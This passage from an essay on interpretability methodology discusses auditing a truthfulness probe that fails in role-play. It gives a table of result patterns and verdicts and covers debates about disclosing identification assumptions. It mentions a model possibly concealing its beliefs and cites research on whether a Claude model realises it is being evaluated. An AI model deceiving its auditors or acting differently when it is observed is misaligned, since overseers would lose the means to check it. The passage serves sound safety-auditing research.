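The developer can still act. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* argues that uncertainty need only limit uses that some of the remaining explanations would justify and others would not. Under all three explanations, the developer has no evidence that the original probe works in role-play and should stop relying on it there. Clearing the model, or accusing it of concealment, would require knowing which explanation is right.

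If the auditor had trustworthy labels for only 30 transcripts, the verdict would be "underpowered" rather than "not identified", because more labels of the same kind would eventually settle the question.

### From patterns of results to verdicts

| Pattern of results | Verdict | Main assumption | Cheapest next measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target AUROC matches the source, but error rates at the old threshold are worse | Outdated threshold | The target labels are right | Reset the threshold on new target cases and recount the errors |
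| The test had little chance of detecting a useful signal | Underpowered | The auditor's estimate of the signal's size is realistic | Label more target cases, beginning with the rarer class |
| The model also gives wrong answers when asked neutrally | Labels may not match the model's beliefs | Neutral answers reflect belief | Rescore the probe on questions the model gets right |
| The frozen probe follows a rival label on conflict cases, and nobody has trained a pooled probe | Aliasing found, fault not yet located | No other rival label varies with this one | Train a pooled probe that includes conflict cases |
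| A pooled probe works in both settings on unseen templates | Probe-side fault | The wording doesn't reveal the labels | Run a text-only classifier on the same split |
| Separate probes work in each setting, but a pooled probe fails in one | Model-side fault for this kind of probe and site | The pooled probe had enough data | Double the pooled training set |
| Refitted and pooled probes fail in the target, though the same budget works in the source | No tested probe reads the target, which supports a model-side fault | The target texts contain evidence of the property | Try other layers and token positions |
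| The changed-relation term is large where activations overlap | Model-side fault at those activations | Selection was ignorable, and both settings used one labelling rule | Label a random sample of the rejected source cases |
| Nobody can check the target labels | Not identified | None that the available data can test | Put questions with known answers into the target setting |

More than one row can apply. In the first version of the invented case, the conflict cases matched the fourth row until the pooled probe's result changed the verdict to the fifth. An auditor should deal with the first three rows before drawing conclusions from the others.

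### Proposals to disclose identification assumptions

Published interpretability studies rarely list their assumptions in this way, and several position papers argue that they should. Lin and Liu want researchers to include a numbered list of assumptions and to state in the abstract whether their claims are causal and, if so, how the evidence is supposed to establish them. For each important assumption, researchers would also have to offer a test, a sensitivity analysis or a finding that would count against it. The proposal follows econometrics, where researchers normally defend a causal claim by stating its assumptions.

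The main criticism is that papers use a measure of success as if it were an argument for a cause. For example, a paper may show that deleting a direction changes a model's behaviour without explaining why that identifies the direction as the mechanism. Two coders audited 30 papers and found this substitution in 19 when they settled their disagreements strictly and in 26 when they settled them leniently. They found no paper with a section on identification assumptions.

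That last result is weaker than it sounds because the coders saw only each paper's abstract and basic details such as its title and venue, which usually wouldn't reveal a section in the main text. The ten-paper audit had the same result and included a search of the main text, but it had one coder and a hand-picked sample.

Joshi and colleagues checked whether the wording of papers could imply more than their methods support. Claude Opus 4.5 annotated 186 claims from 50 papers, and people checked part of its work. Of the 185 claims it could score, 53.5% had such wording, or 47% after allowing for conventional phrases such as "the circuit". When seven models repeated the annotation under a fixed procedure, their rates ranged from 34% to 66%. The problem looks common, but the rate depends heavily on the annotator. Joshi and colleagues warn against treating these rates as evidence that the findings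 are unreliable.

Lin and Liu's rule covers only causal claims, so it would apply to "the probe failed because of its training data" but not to "a linear probe can read truth at this site." The equal budget in the invented audit helps test the causal claim. The training examples change while their number, the site and the kind of probe stay fixed, so the comparison is a small experiment on the training data.

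The most direct objection is that interpretability should be judged by results. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes its team's move away from reverse-engineering models and towards work it can measure on proxy tasks, which stand in for the real goal. Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, cites Anthropic's research on whether a Claude model realises it is being evaluated, where simple steering worked better than complex methods. Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, propose judging research by the decisions it makes possible outside interpretability. They do not dismiss exploratory work, but they want researchers to say who could act on a finding and to test whether the action helps.

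Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a proxy is informative only if it rules out explanations that would succeed there and fail on the real goal. The invented probe's 0.96 on held-out data did not do this, because a probe that read only the instructed answer would have achieved it too. The pragmatists are still right that some decisions don't need a diagnosis. The developer could have withdrawn the probe from role-play as soon as the 0.42 was confirmed. The diagnosis matters for deciding whether to train a new probe or investigate the model next.

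Another objection is that authors would paste in standard paragraphs that nobody reads. Lin and Liu answer that reviewers should tell real assumptions and tests from perfunctory ones, but their own audit gives some reason to doubt that reviewers can. Its two coders agreed on whether the abstract disclosed assumptions for only 57% of papers, and Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.26. Lin and Liu take this as a sign that papers are unclear, but it may equally mean that the standard is hard to apply, in which case reviewers would struggle with it too. Requiring authors to name one result that would reverse their verdict might be easier to enforce, because a reviewer can check whether they looked for it.
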